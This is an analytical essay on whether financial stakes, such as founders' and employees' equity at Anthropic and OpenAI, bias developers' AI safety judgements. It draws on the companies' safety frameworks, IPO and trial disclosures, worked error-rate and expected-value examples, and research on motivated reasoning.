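# Whether financial stakes and wealth make AI developers' safety judgements less reliable

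## What a financial stake is and when a safety judgement is reliable

The companies that build the most capable AI models largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to develop further and to release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test their own models, compare the results with rules they wrote, and let their executives decide. Many of the people involved own shares whose value depends on what the company releases and when. Critics doubt that anyone can fairly judge a product that may make them rich. Defenders reply that these people know the models best, that an accident would ruin them too, and that they have sometimes given up money for safety.

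The dispute is about safety judgements: conclusions by a company or its staff about how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards suffice.

### How a company decides to release a model

Large AI companies usually work from a safety framework, a published set of rules for which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Anthropic published the first one in 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

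Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It chose them because each could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each kind has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing way to cause severe harm significantly easier, for example by giving a novice real help in producing a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented way to cause severe harm. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

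Staff first run automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance. They may add slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. The results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group reads a second report on the safeguards and recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, though OpenAI's board may reverse the decision.

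In May, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The last step, the release decision, seems to have stayed the same so far. In November, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or his delegate makes that decision.

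Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, staff write a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting release plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, normally hear of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway. Even so, Stokel-Walker could not tell from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

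Developers' safety judgements depend on discretion as well as test results. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. It uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

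Nine months later, Anthropic gave two answers in two days about whether its current threshold for AI-driven research, which concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress, had been met. On 9 November it wrote that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it told the US securities regulator that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the two statements and points out that both can be true. But they show how much a judgement about the threshold depends on the people who interpret the evidence.

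### What counts as a stake

A financial stake is anything worth money that a person or company gains or loses depending on the safety judgement. A salary that stays the same whatever the judgement is not a stake in this sense, but the possibility of losing the job because of the judgement is.

The most familiar kind of financial stake is equity, which is ownership of part of a company, held as shares or rights to shares. It gains value when a successful release makes the company worth more. Founders' and early employees' equity can be worth very large sums. Much employee equity vests, which means the promised shares become the employee's own on a schedule, often over several years. Someone who resigns over a safety dispute gives up any equity that has not yet vested.

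Company revenue is also a financial stake for employees without shares, because it pays for their budgets, bonuses and jobs. Delaying a release loses sales, and safeguards cost money even when the release goes ahead. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Future funding is a similar stake, since a company that has to raise capital for its next model wants to show investors progress. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, nine days after its filing about the research threshold.

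People's careers can also give them a stake in a safety judgement. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms and need to be reappointed by the executive whose launches they review. An outside assessor may own no shares and still want the next contract. Anthropic accounts for this in its rules for the external reviewers of its Risk Reports. The rules bar the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the reporting chain from having a financial interest in Anthropic, and their revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. These rules don't apply to the two people who make the ultimate determination, who work for Anthropic.

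Equity also gives its owner a reason to care about safety, though a weaker one than the public has. A shareholder loses money if a model causes a disaster, and a company with a reputation for recklessness may lose customers. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, and most victims of a severe harm, as OpenAI defines the term, would own no shares. The profits from a release also tend to arrive sooner than any accident.

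### Conflict of interest

One of medicine's most widely used definitions of a conflict of interest comes from *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, a 1993 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. Thompson distinguished a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, from a secondary one, such as financial gain. A conflict of interest exists under conditions where professional judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by the secondary one (quoted in Steinbrook, 2004, *Medical Journals, the News Media and Conflict of Interest*). For an AI company, the primary interest is a correct answer about the danger of a model, and the secondary interest is the money that depends on the answer.

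Under Thompson's definition, a conflict of interest is a situation a person is in. A judge whose brother is on trial has one before she hears any evidence, even if she would rule fairly. The words "tends to" refer to what usually happens to people in that position, which may differ from what happened in a particular case. To say that an AI executive has a conflict of interest is therefore to describe a risk, not to accuse anyone of misconduct. A clean record does not refute the claim, because the executive is still in the same situation.

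The secondary interest is not improper in itself, since companies have to pay their staff and shares are a normal way to do it. Other things besides money can also sway a judgement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes as Anthropic's chief executive that the company's strategy of drawing rivals towards safer practice works better when it is in the lead, and he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. An employee who accepts that argument has a reason to favour release even if they own no shares. Rules on conflicts still sensibly concentrate on financial interests, because an outsider can count them, a company can disclose them, and the holder can sell them or give them away, whereas nobody can do the same with devotion to a mission.

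### Three different failures

Arguments about AI companies often run together three things that can go wrong when money bears on a safety judgement.

A researcher who owns shares in an AI developer may look at an ambiguous test result and sincerely but wrongly conclude that the model is harmless. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest*, a teaching resource on research ethics, describes how unintentional bias can enter at every stage of a study, from the choice of approach and the enrolment of subjects to the reading of even objective measurements and the choice of statistics. It says such bias can be a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct because the people who have it do not know that it has changed their behaviour.

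A person may also report something they do not believe. For example, a researcher may privately think a model is dangerous but sign a reassuring report anyway, or leave a worrying test out of it. Misreporting usually leaves evidence, because private messages and early drafts differ from the published text, and a colleague can reveal the difference. If people sincerely hold a mistaken belief, an investigator who reads every email will find them saying the same thing in private as in public.

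A person may also see the danger clearly, describe it honestly and accept it on behalf of others. Suppose an executive thinks a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, publishes that figure and releases the model. The executive has not made a factual error or lied, but the judgement is still at fault if they accepted the danger because they would profit while the harm would fall on people who had no say. Some acceptance of risk is unavoidable, because no safeguard is perfect. OpenAI explicitly gives its chief executive the job of accepting residual risk, and Anthropic commits to explaining in each Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks.

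The distinction matters because a defence against one charge often doesn't answer another. Clearly honest staff are unlikely to misreport, but their honesty doesn't prevent mistaken beliefs. Better tests make such beliefs rarer, but they don't stop an executive who reads the results correctly from going ahead anyway.

### Reliability as two error rates

A safety verdict is reliable to the extent that it separates safe models from unsafe ones. An assessor can err by clearing an unsafe model or by raising the alarm about a safe one. It makes no difference to someone outside the company whether a false "safe" came from a mistaken belief or a lie, so both count towards the same error rate. These rates do not capture cases where a developer knowingly accepts a danger, because the verdict may be accurate.

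In an invented example, two assessors judge the same 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe. The neutral assessor catches 90% of the unsafe models and clears 90% of the safe ones. The other assessor, who would profit from release and leans towards it, catches only 50% of the unsafe models and clears 97% of the safe ones.

| | Neutral assessor | Leaning assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models caught, of 100 | 90 | 50 |
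| Unsafe models cleared, of 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe models cleared, of 900 | 810 | 873 |
| Safe models flagged, of 900 | 90 | 27 |
| Chance of danger after a "safe" verdict | 10 of 820, or 1.2% | 50 of 923, or 5.4% |
| Chance of danger after an "unsafe" verdict | 90 of 180, or 50% | 50 of 77, or 65% |

Before any verdict, the chance of danger is 10%. Reassurance from the neutral assessor lowers it to 1.2%, but reassurance from the leaning assessor lowers it only to 5.4%. Reassurance from an interested party is therefore weaker evidence than reassurance from a neutral one, while a warning from an interested party is stronger evidence, because an assessor who leans towards reassurance seldom raises a false alarm.

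A single accuracy score would hide the problem, because the leaning assessor judges 923 models correctly and the neutral one only 900. The leaning assessor raises 63 fewer false alarms but misses 40 more dangers, which is better overall only if a missed danger is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a needless delay. Hardly anyone would accept that ratio when a missed danger could kill thousands of people and a needless delay makes a product late.

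Agreement among insiders is also weaker evidence than it seems. If two leaning assessors erred independently, a second "safe" verdict would lower the chance of danger from 5.4% to 2.9%. If they err on the same models because they own the same shares, the chance stays at 5.4%.

A warning deserves extra weight only if giving it goes against the assessor's financial interest. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating, which obliged the company to add stronger safeguards. The rating appears to go against OpenAI's commercial interest, but a claim that a model is dangerously capable can also impress customers and investors. If such publicity raised the leaning assessor's false alarm rate from 3% to 10%, its warning would mean a 36% chance of danger, and the neutral assessor's warning would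 be better evidence.

Real companies' error rates are much harder to find. OpenAI says it wants tests with high "recall", the share of dangerous models that a test catches, and high "precision", the share of its alarms that are correct. Outsiders can rarely check either figure for a company's final judgements. If the company holds a model back, public use can't show whether it was harmless, and a dangerous model may be on sale for a long time before anyone misuses it.

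### Whether pointing to a stake is a fallacy

Defenders of the companies can object that doubting a safety judgement because of the developer's financial stake is a circumstantial ad hominem, which rejects a claim because of the speaker's circumstances and ignores what the speaker says. They are right about the model itself, since its ability to help with a cyberattack doesn't depend on whether the person who tested it owns shares. If a company publishes its tests, data and reasoning, and others can repeat the work, the tester's shareholding has no bearing on whether the conclusion follows.

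Much of what companies offer the public, however, is testimony that outsiders have to take on trust. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", and that the company has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can confirm that a release came late, but they cannot observe the revenue it would have earned or what the company would do in a situation that has not arisen. When the only reason to believe a statement is that a particular person made it, the evidence includes how reliable such people are in that position, and a financial stake bears directly on their reliability.

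The error rates also set a limit on the discount. A "safe" verdict from the leaning assessor still lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 5.4%. At worst, an assessor who called every model safe would leave it at 10%. Someone who concludes that a model is probably dangerous because a shareholder called it safe does commit the fallacy, as does someone who ignores a published test because a shareholder ran it.

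The same document often contains both argument and testimony. Under Anthropic's rules, a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" when a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. If such a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold, at least one outside reviewer without a financial interest must examine a nearly complete text and publish comments. Financial interests also make the companies' critics less reliable when they ask to be trusted, including rivals who would gain from a competitor's delay and consultants who sell safety audits.

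## How much money depends on the judgement

In 2026, outsiders got solid figures for what people at AI developers own. In May, two founders of OpenAI disclosed the value of their stakes under oath in a lawsuit. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public and had to publish how many shares its founders and directors held.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share, of which the company received $91.6 billion. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought a further $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

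Published valuations of the company differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count different shares. A Reuters report, Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, gives about $1.1 trillion without employees' stock options and restricted stock, and about $1.5 trillion with them. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of a share that the employee receives once it vests. The share counts in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a repost on a news site, account for the difference:

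| Shares | Number | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the offering | 13.20 billion | $1,096 billion |
| Employee options | 1.77 billion | $147 billion |
| Unvested restricted stock units | 1.07 billion | $89 billion |
| Reserved for future grants | 2.05 billion | $170 billion |
| All potential shares | 18.09 billion | about $1,500 billion |

The smaller total leaves out employees' options and units, and the larger one includes $170 billion of shares that Anthropic has not yet granted, so neither measures what people own today.

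Valuations that include potential shares are easily confused with those that leave them out. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) valued the company at $1.27 trillion, while CNA's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* valued it at $1.75 trillion. On 28 November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's value had slipped from $1.76 trillion to nearer $1 trillion. The share price had fallen only about 5% by then, so most of the apparent loss seems to come from switching between the two counts. On 3 December the shares closed at a record $121.04. A German market report, *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), put the company's value at about $1.6 trillion at that price, leaving out the potential shares. Including them would give about $2.2 trillion.

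Anthropic's seven founders each held between 237 and 241 million shares after the offering, according to the prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Gulf News' *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic’s IPO?* valued their stakes at $138.9 billion in total at the offer price, or just under $20 billion each. At the record share price in December, each stake was worth about $29 billion.

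Each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering. At $83 a share, each sale brought in about $280 million, up from the $250 million that a *Barron's* article carried by the Indian newspaper Mint had estimated at an assumed price of $74. Together, the seven sales equal the number of shares that existing holders sold, so no other insider sold in the offering itself. The founders still hold about 98.6% of what they had. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, though Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, notes that the pledges are not legally binding.

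A founder who does safety research stands to gain or lose about as much from the share price as one who runs the business, because their stakes are similar. Dario Amodei, who shares the final say on whether Anthropic's risk assessments are adequate, held a stake worth about $28.7 billion at the December record. Christopher Olah, who leads the company's research into what happens inside its models, held about $29 billion.

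Anthropic's outside directors, who normally hear about release decisions after they are made, have much less money at stake. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Christopher Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, each had share rights worth under $1 million at the offer price, although Liddell then bought about $3.5 million of shares. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, had holdings worth about $14.6 million.

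### What ordinary employees hold

Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*, puts employees' equity at about $232 billion at the offer price, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 staff. Options and restricted units account for nearly all of this, so the figure probably leaves out shares that staff already owned.

Employees' holdings vary widely around the average, and outsiders can only estimate them. Hill.com, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million, 2,800 hold more than $10 million and nearly 600 hold more than $100 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. The research firm Sacra estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees held at least $1 million, but it counted only vested equity and assumed a slightly lower valuation. VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record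 $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that Reuters could not verify either estimate because the prospectus did not break down the total by employee.

At the end of September, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. They would forfeit the remaining $46 billion, nearly two-fifths of the total, if they resigned.

Employees also have to wait to sell most of their equity, and its value when they sell will depend partly on the models that Anthropic releases in the meantime. Those who are not founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, sold shares worth about $75 million on 27 November, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*, an automated market feed.

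### What the OpenAI trial disclosed

OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, and the best figures for its insiders' stakes come from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and later started a rival, sued it in 2024. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying its charitable mission and enriching themselves.

Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist, valued his at about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). Altman, who has the final say on releases, holds no direct equity.

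Musk's lawyer confronted Brockman with a line from his private 2017 journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also asked why Brockman had not donated most of his earnings to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The journal line is good evidence that Brockman was thinking about personal wealth while OpenAI was still a nonprofit, but much weaker evidence about his safety judgements, because a person can want a billion dollars and still put the mission first. Musk's lawyer also had every reason to pick the most damaging passage.

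OpenAI's leaders also had a reason to seek investors that had nothing to do with personal wealth. O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, describes how they came to believe that progress would take far more computing power than donors could pay for. Musk wrote in 2018 that the work needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". O'Brien concludes that people still dispute how far profit drove OpenAI's change to a commercial company.

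After two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims. As Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the mission or enriched themselves unjustly. The case therefore does not prove that their motives were good or bad.

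Sutskever's case suggests that we can't safely infer how people will act from the shares they hold. He helped to remove Altman briefly in 2023, although he was a co-founder of the company and had a great deal to lose if it collapsed. But the $7 billion figure is what his stake was worth in 2026, and he may have thought he was risking much less in 2023.

### Google and Meta

Staff at Google and Meta also receive shares, but their value depends less on any one AI model because both companies earn most of their money from advertising. Suppose postponing a model reduces its developer's value by $50 billion. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 (5%) if the company were worth $1 trillion, but $25,000 (1.25%) if it were worth $4 trillion.

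OpenAI has no comparable business to fall back on. In early December, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stalled at about $50 billion, almost 20% below its target for the quarter, and attributed this to the muted reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. *Anthropic Aktie*, which relays the report, links it to overnight falls in Anthropic's and Nvidia's shares.

Google has a financial stake in the safety judgements of a competitor, Anthropic, as well as in its own. Quiroz-Gutierrez valued Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic at $316 billion combined, more than twice what the seven founders hold. Anthropic also expects to pay each of the two companies around $110 billion for computing in the coming years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article in Mint. Google's interest in Anthropic is small for any one Google employee, though, because it is spread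 over all of Google's shares. A manager at Google who works only on AI may still get a bonus or promotion because of a single release.

### What a delay costs

If holding back a model lowers the share price by 5%, the loss to each holder follows directly:

| Holder | Value of holding | Loss from a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with a modest stake | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Average Anthropic employee, at the offer price | $44 million | $2.2 million |
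| Sutskever, in May 2026 | $7 billion | $350 million |
| Amodei, at the December record | $28.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| A founder with Brockman's approximate stake | $30 billion | $1.5 billion |

The amount someone can expect to lose by raising a concern also depends on their influence. If delaying a release would cut the value of the company's shares by 5%, and an employee's critical report has a one in ten chance of causing the delay, an employee with $2 million in shares loses $10,000 on average by writing it. A chief executive who can stop the release alone would take the full 5% loss on their shares. At Anthropic, the people with the largest holdings also have the most influence.

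The 5% is an assumption, and a delay alone would probably cost less. If all of a company's future profits arrived six weeks late, and investors discounted future money at 12% a year, the company's value would fall by about 1.3%. A 5% fall would require a delay of more than five months. A short delay would lower the value by 5% only if investors expected competitors to win customers in the meantime and keep them. The amount a company loses by delaying therefore depends heavily on whether its competitors delay too.

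Anthropic's shares did not obviously fall after a recent training delay. Amodei said that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen security and alignment. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* listed this news on a day when the shares rose from $91.88 to $98.85. The same page listed strong revenue growth and the shares' expected inclusion in a stock index, so the rise doesn't prove that the delay cost nothing. It is still some evidence against the idea that caution always lowers a company's share price.

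Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Altman said OpenAI had delayed its share offering to address safety concerns. If that was the reason, OpenAI's insiders gave up an early chance to sell their shares for the sake of safety. But the disappointing revenue reported later would have been another reason to wait.

A 5% fall is also small compared with the usual movements in Anthropic's share price. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, closed 13% lower, and fell by more than 10% on the second day, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). On 3 December they rose by 8.3%, which added about $2.2 billion to Amodei's holding. Someone used to such swings may give little thought to a possible 5% loss, at least if they expect the price to recover.

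### When release pays the developer but harms society

Money can distort a release decision even when nobody is mistaken about the danger. Let p be the chance that a release ends in disaster, B the decision-maker's private gain if it goes well, and L their private loss if it does not. On average, release pays the decision-maker when

(1 − p) × B > p × L, which is the same as p < B / (B + L).

With B = 1 and L = 20, the limit is 1/21, or 4.8%. This ratio fits an owner whose shares gain 5% after a successful release and become worthless after a disaster. The size of the holding makes no difference here, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. An employee with $2 million in shares and a founder with $30 billion would accept the same risk if they cared only about money.

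If society as a whole would gain 5 from the release and lose 1,000 in a disaster, it benefits on average only when the chance of disaster is below 5/1,005, or about 0.5%. Between 0.5% and the developer's limit of 4.8%, release benefits the developer on average but harms society. At a 2% chance of disaster, the developer gains an average of 0.58 (0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20), while society loses 15.1 (0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 1,000).

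The two limits differ because the developer receives a fifth of the gain but bears only a fiftieth of the loss. If both shares were equal, the limits would be the same, and a shareholder would make the same choice as a neutral official. A developer can also be too cautious. If society stood to lose only 50 in the disaster, its limit would rise to 9.1%, but the developer's would stay at 4.8%. For example, a company could hold back a useful medical model because it would take most of the blame for an accident while patients would receive most of the benefit.

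How much of a loss falls on the owners depends on the size of the disaster and on the courts. At a valuation of $1.6 trillion, Anthropic's shareholders could in principle absorb damages of several hundred billion dollars, a scale of economic loss that OpenAI calls severe. As the company's value rises, its owners have more to lose from a disaster of that size. However, the company limits its liability in its terms of service, and its owners can lose only what their shares are worth. It has also warned investors that a catastrophe might cause more harm than it could insure against.

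### Whether developers would share the loss

Defenders can object that this calculation sets L far too low, because developers and their families would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. A rational shareholder would not risk that for a 5% gain.

The objection is weak for disasters that would not kill most people. If an AI-assisted attack killed 10,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people at random, a given developer would have about a one in 820,000 chance of dying. Such an attack would still meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

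The objection is much stronger for a catastrophe that would kill everyone. Suppose the developer's loss rises from 20 to 100 because they would die too. Their limit then falls from 4.8% to 1.0%, which is still twice society's limit of 0.5%. To match society's limit, the developer would have to regard the disaster as 200 times as bad as the release is good.

In money, that means an employee with $2 million in shares would have to turn down $100,000 if it came with a one in 200 chance of death. Many people would probably refuse. A founder with $30 billion would have to turn down $1.5 billion on the same terms. Some founders would also refuse, especially if another billion would change little in their lives, but this is less certain. People without shares would run the same risk of death for a much smaller benefit, such as getting a better product a few months earlier. If everyone died, the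 figure of 1,000 for society's loss would be far too low, so society's limit would fall as well.

Concern for other people also narrows the gap. If the developer in the original example gave society's gains and losses a tenth of the weight of their own, B would rise to 1.5 and L to 120, and the limit would fall to 1.2%. This developer would accept much less risk than a wholly selfish one, but still more than twice as much as society should.

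Competition can make fear of death less likely to stop a developer from releasing a risky model. The developer who counts their own death would lose 100 in a catastrophe. At a 2% risk they would hold the model back, because the expected loss of 2 exceeds the expected gain of 0.98. But if they believe that rivals would create a 1.5% risk of the same catastrophe anyway, they would count only the extra half a percentage point against their own release. That is an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the expected gain, so they would release the model.

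The same belief also improves the public case for release. Society would gain 4.9 on average and lose 5 from the added risk, so the release would be only slightly harmful. If rivals posed a risk of 1.6% instead of 1.5%, the release would be slightly beneficial. Whether it benefits society therefore depends on a small difference in a risk that nobody can measure directly and that the developer has a financial reason to overestimate.

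## How a stake can change what a person sincerely believes

A developer who overestimates the danger of rivals' models or underestimates the danger of their own may sincerely believe the estimate. Such beliefs can form through what psychologists call motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want, usually without noticing.

Kunda (1990) reviewed the research in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* and proposed that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They usually accept the unwelcome answer if they can't build one. When they succeed, they feel objective because they have reasons for their belief. They don't notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that a different wish might have led them to an equally good case for the opposite view.

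### Where the bias enters

People who are testing an idea tend to look for cases that fit it, so bias can begin with the question they ask. In an experiment by Snyder and Cantor that Kunda describes, participants read about someone's behaviour and days later judged whether that person suited a particular job. Those who considered a job for an extravert reported more facts that pointed to extraversion than those who considered a job for an introvert. Each group also found the person better suited to the job it was asked about. The participants had no reason to want either answer. People who do want a particular answer may therefore become biased just by asking a question that favours it, such as "Is this model safe?" instead of "How could this model cause harm?" Kunda thought that this alone could explain all the results she reviewed, although wanting an answer might also make people search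 harder for support.

People also judge unwelcome evidence more harshly. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one concluding that it deterred crime and one concluding the opposite. Both groups found more fault with the study they disagreed with, citing small samples or missing controls, and both came away with more extreme views. These are ordinary scientific criticisms, but participants applied them based on a study's conclusion rather than its method. Before the researchers showed them a list of criticisms, a single study swayed people on both sides. People seem to accept unwelcome evidence when they can't find fault with it. This suggests that expertise may be little protection, because an experienced AI researcher can find a flaw in almost any test without a list.

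Wanting something to be true can also affect when people stop looking for evidence. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Ditto and Lopez had participants judge a student by turning over cards with information about him. According to Decision Science News, people who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while people who liked him kept looking for something favourable.

Rechecking only unwelcome results can distort a conclusion even if every test is sound. Suppose a test misses 10% of unsafe models. A team accepts every "safe" result, but repeats the test after every "unsafe" one and goes by the second result. An unsafe model then has two chances to pass. If the errors are independent, 19% of unsafe models pass (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), and about 27% pass if the team allows up to two repeats. The team could have a good reason for each repeat, such as a suspected software fault, and never notice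 that it rechecked only the "unsafe" results.

Memory can be one-sided too. Participants who had read that caffeine was bad for their health reported having drunk less of it recently than those who had read that it was good for them. They may just have wanted to make a good impression, but other experiments measured how quickly people recalled memories, which is harder to fake. People who had come to see introversion as an advantage were quicker to recall times when they had behaved like introverts.

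A wish seems to move a judgement within the range that the evidence leaves open, but it seldom reverses a clear result. Klein and Kunda showed participants a man who had got a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower than those who expected to be his partner, and attributed more of his success to luck, but they still rated him above average. Similarly, people who had publicly endorsed a law against free speech became less opposed to it but still opposed it.

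### Experiments that assign a side at random

Employees of AI companies may have been optimistic about AI before they owned any shares, so comparing them with outsiders can't show how the shares affected their beliefs. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning stakes at random.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment based on a real lawsuit in Texas, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. In each of 94 pairs of students, one played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each student read 27 pages of testimony from the case and predicted what a judge who had read the same testimony had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of the true figure, which was $30,560. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, with legal fees increasing every five minutes. Half of the pairs learned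 their sides before they read the testimony, and the other half only after they had read it and made their predictions.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the same case with 49 pairs of business students, who all knew their sides from the start. In 23 of the pairs, both students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before making a prediction.

| Condition | Plaintiffs' average prediction minus defendants' | Pairs that failed to settle |
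|---|---|---|
| 1995: learned side before reading | $18,555 | 28% |
| 1995: learned side after predicting | $6,936 | 6% |
| 1997: no extra instruction | $21,783 | 35% |
| 1997: listed own weaknesses | $4,676 | 4% |

The $6,936 gap can only be chance, since those students did not yet know which side they were on. The gap was much larger among students who knew their sides, even though both sides had read the same pages and would earn more for an accurate answer. Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that the experiment was designed this way because people find it easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

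Telling students about the bias did not improve their predictions or make them more likely to settle. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Listing the weaknesses in their own case worked much better, presumably because it made them look for evidence they would otherwise have overlooked.

In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues tested the same difference in timing with a commission. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. Some learned which investment carried the commission before they compared the two, and others only after they had formed a view. Those who learned before comparing gave more biased recommendations. An adviser can knowingly give bad advice whenever they learn of the commission, so the difference suggests that learning early helped advisers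 persuade themselves that the investment with the commission was better.

Some people appear to want conditions that make self-serving beliefs easier to form. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) ran a series of experiments with more than 9,000 participants in which people could choose between conditions that made such beliefs easier or harder to form. Over 40% preferred the easier conditions, even at a cost, while about 30% preferred the harder ones.

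### What people believe when accuracy pays

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, asked whether people can take a side in public and still judge fairly in private. They first studied 139 professional auditors, who each read five hypothetical cases where the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Some auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for the others. The difference is modest, but the auditors had no real client and no money at stake. They were probably also more careful because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and because the consent form they signed had "bias" in its title.

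In the second experiment, 112 people negotiated the sale of a fictional company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value. They earned $3 if it was within $3 million of the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The advisers probably believed their estimates, since skewing them could only cost them money.

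The advisers knew that their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated how much. On average, sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by $0.89 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these effects would account for only about an eighth of the $7.8 million gap between the two groups. In a third experiment with another 112 people, 57% of the advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were right. An earlier paper, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), called this process "moral seduction" and argued that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

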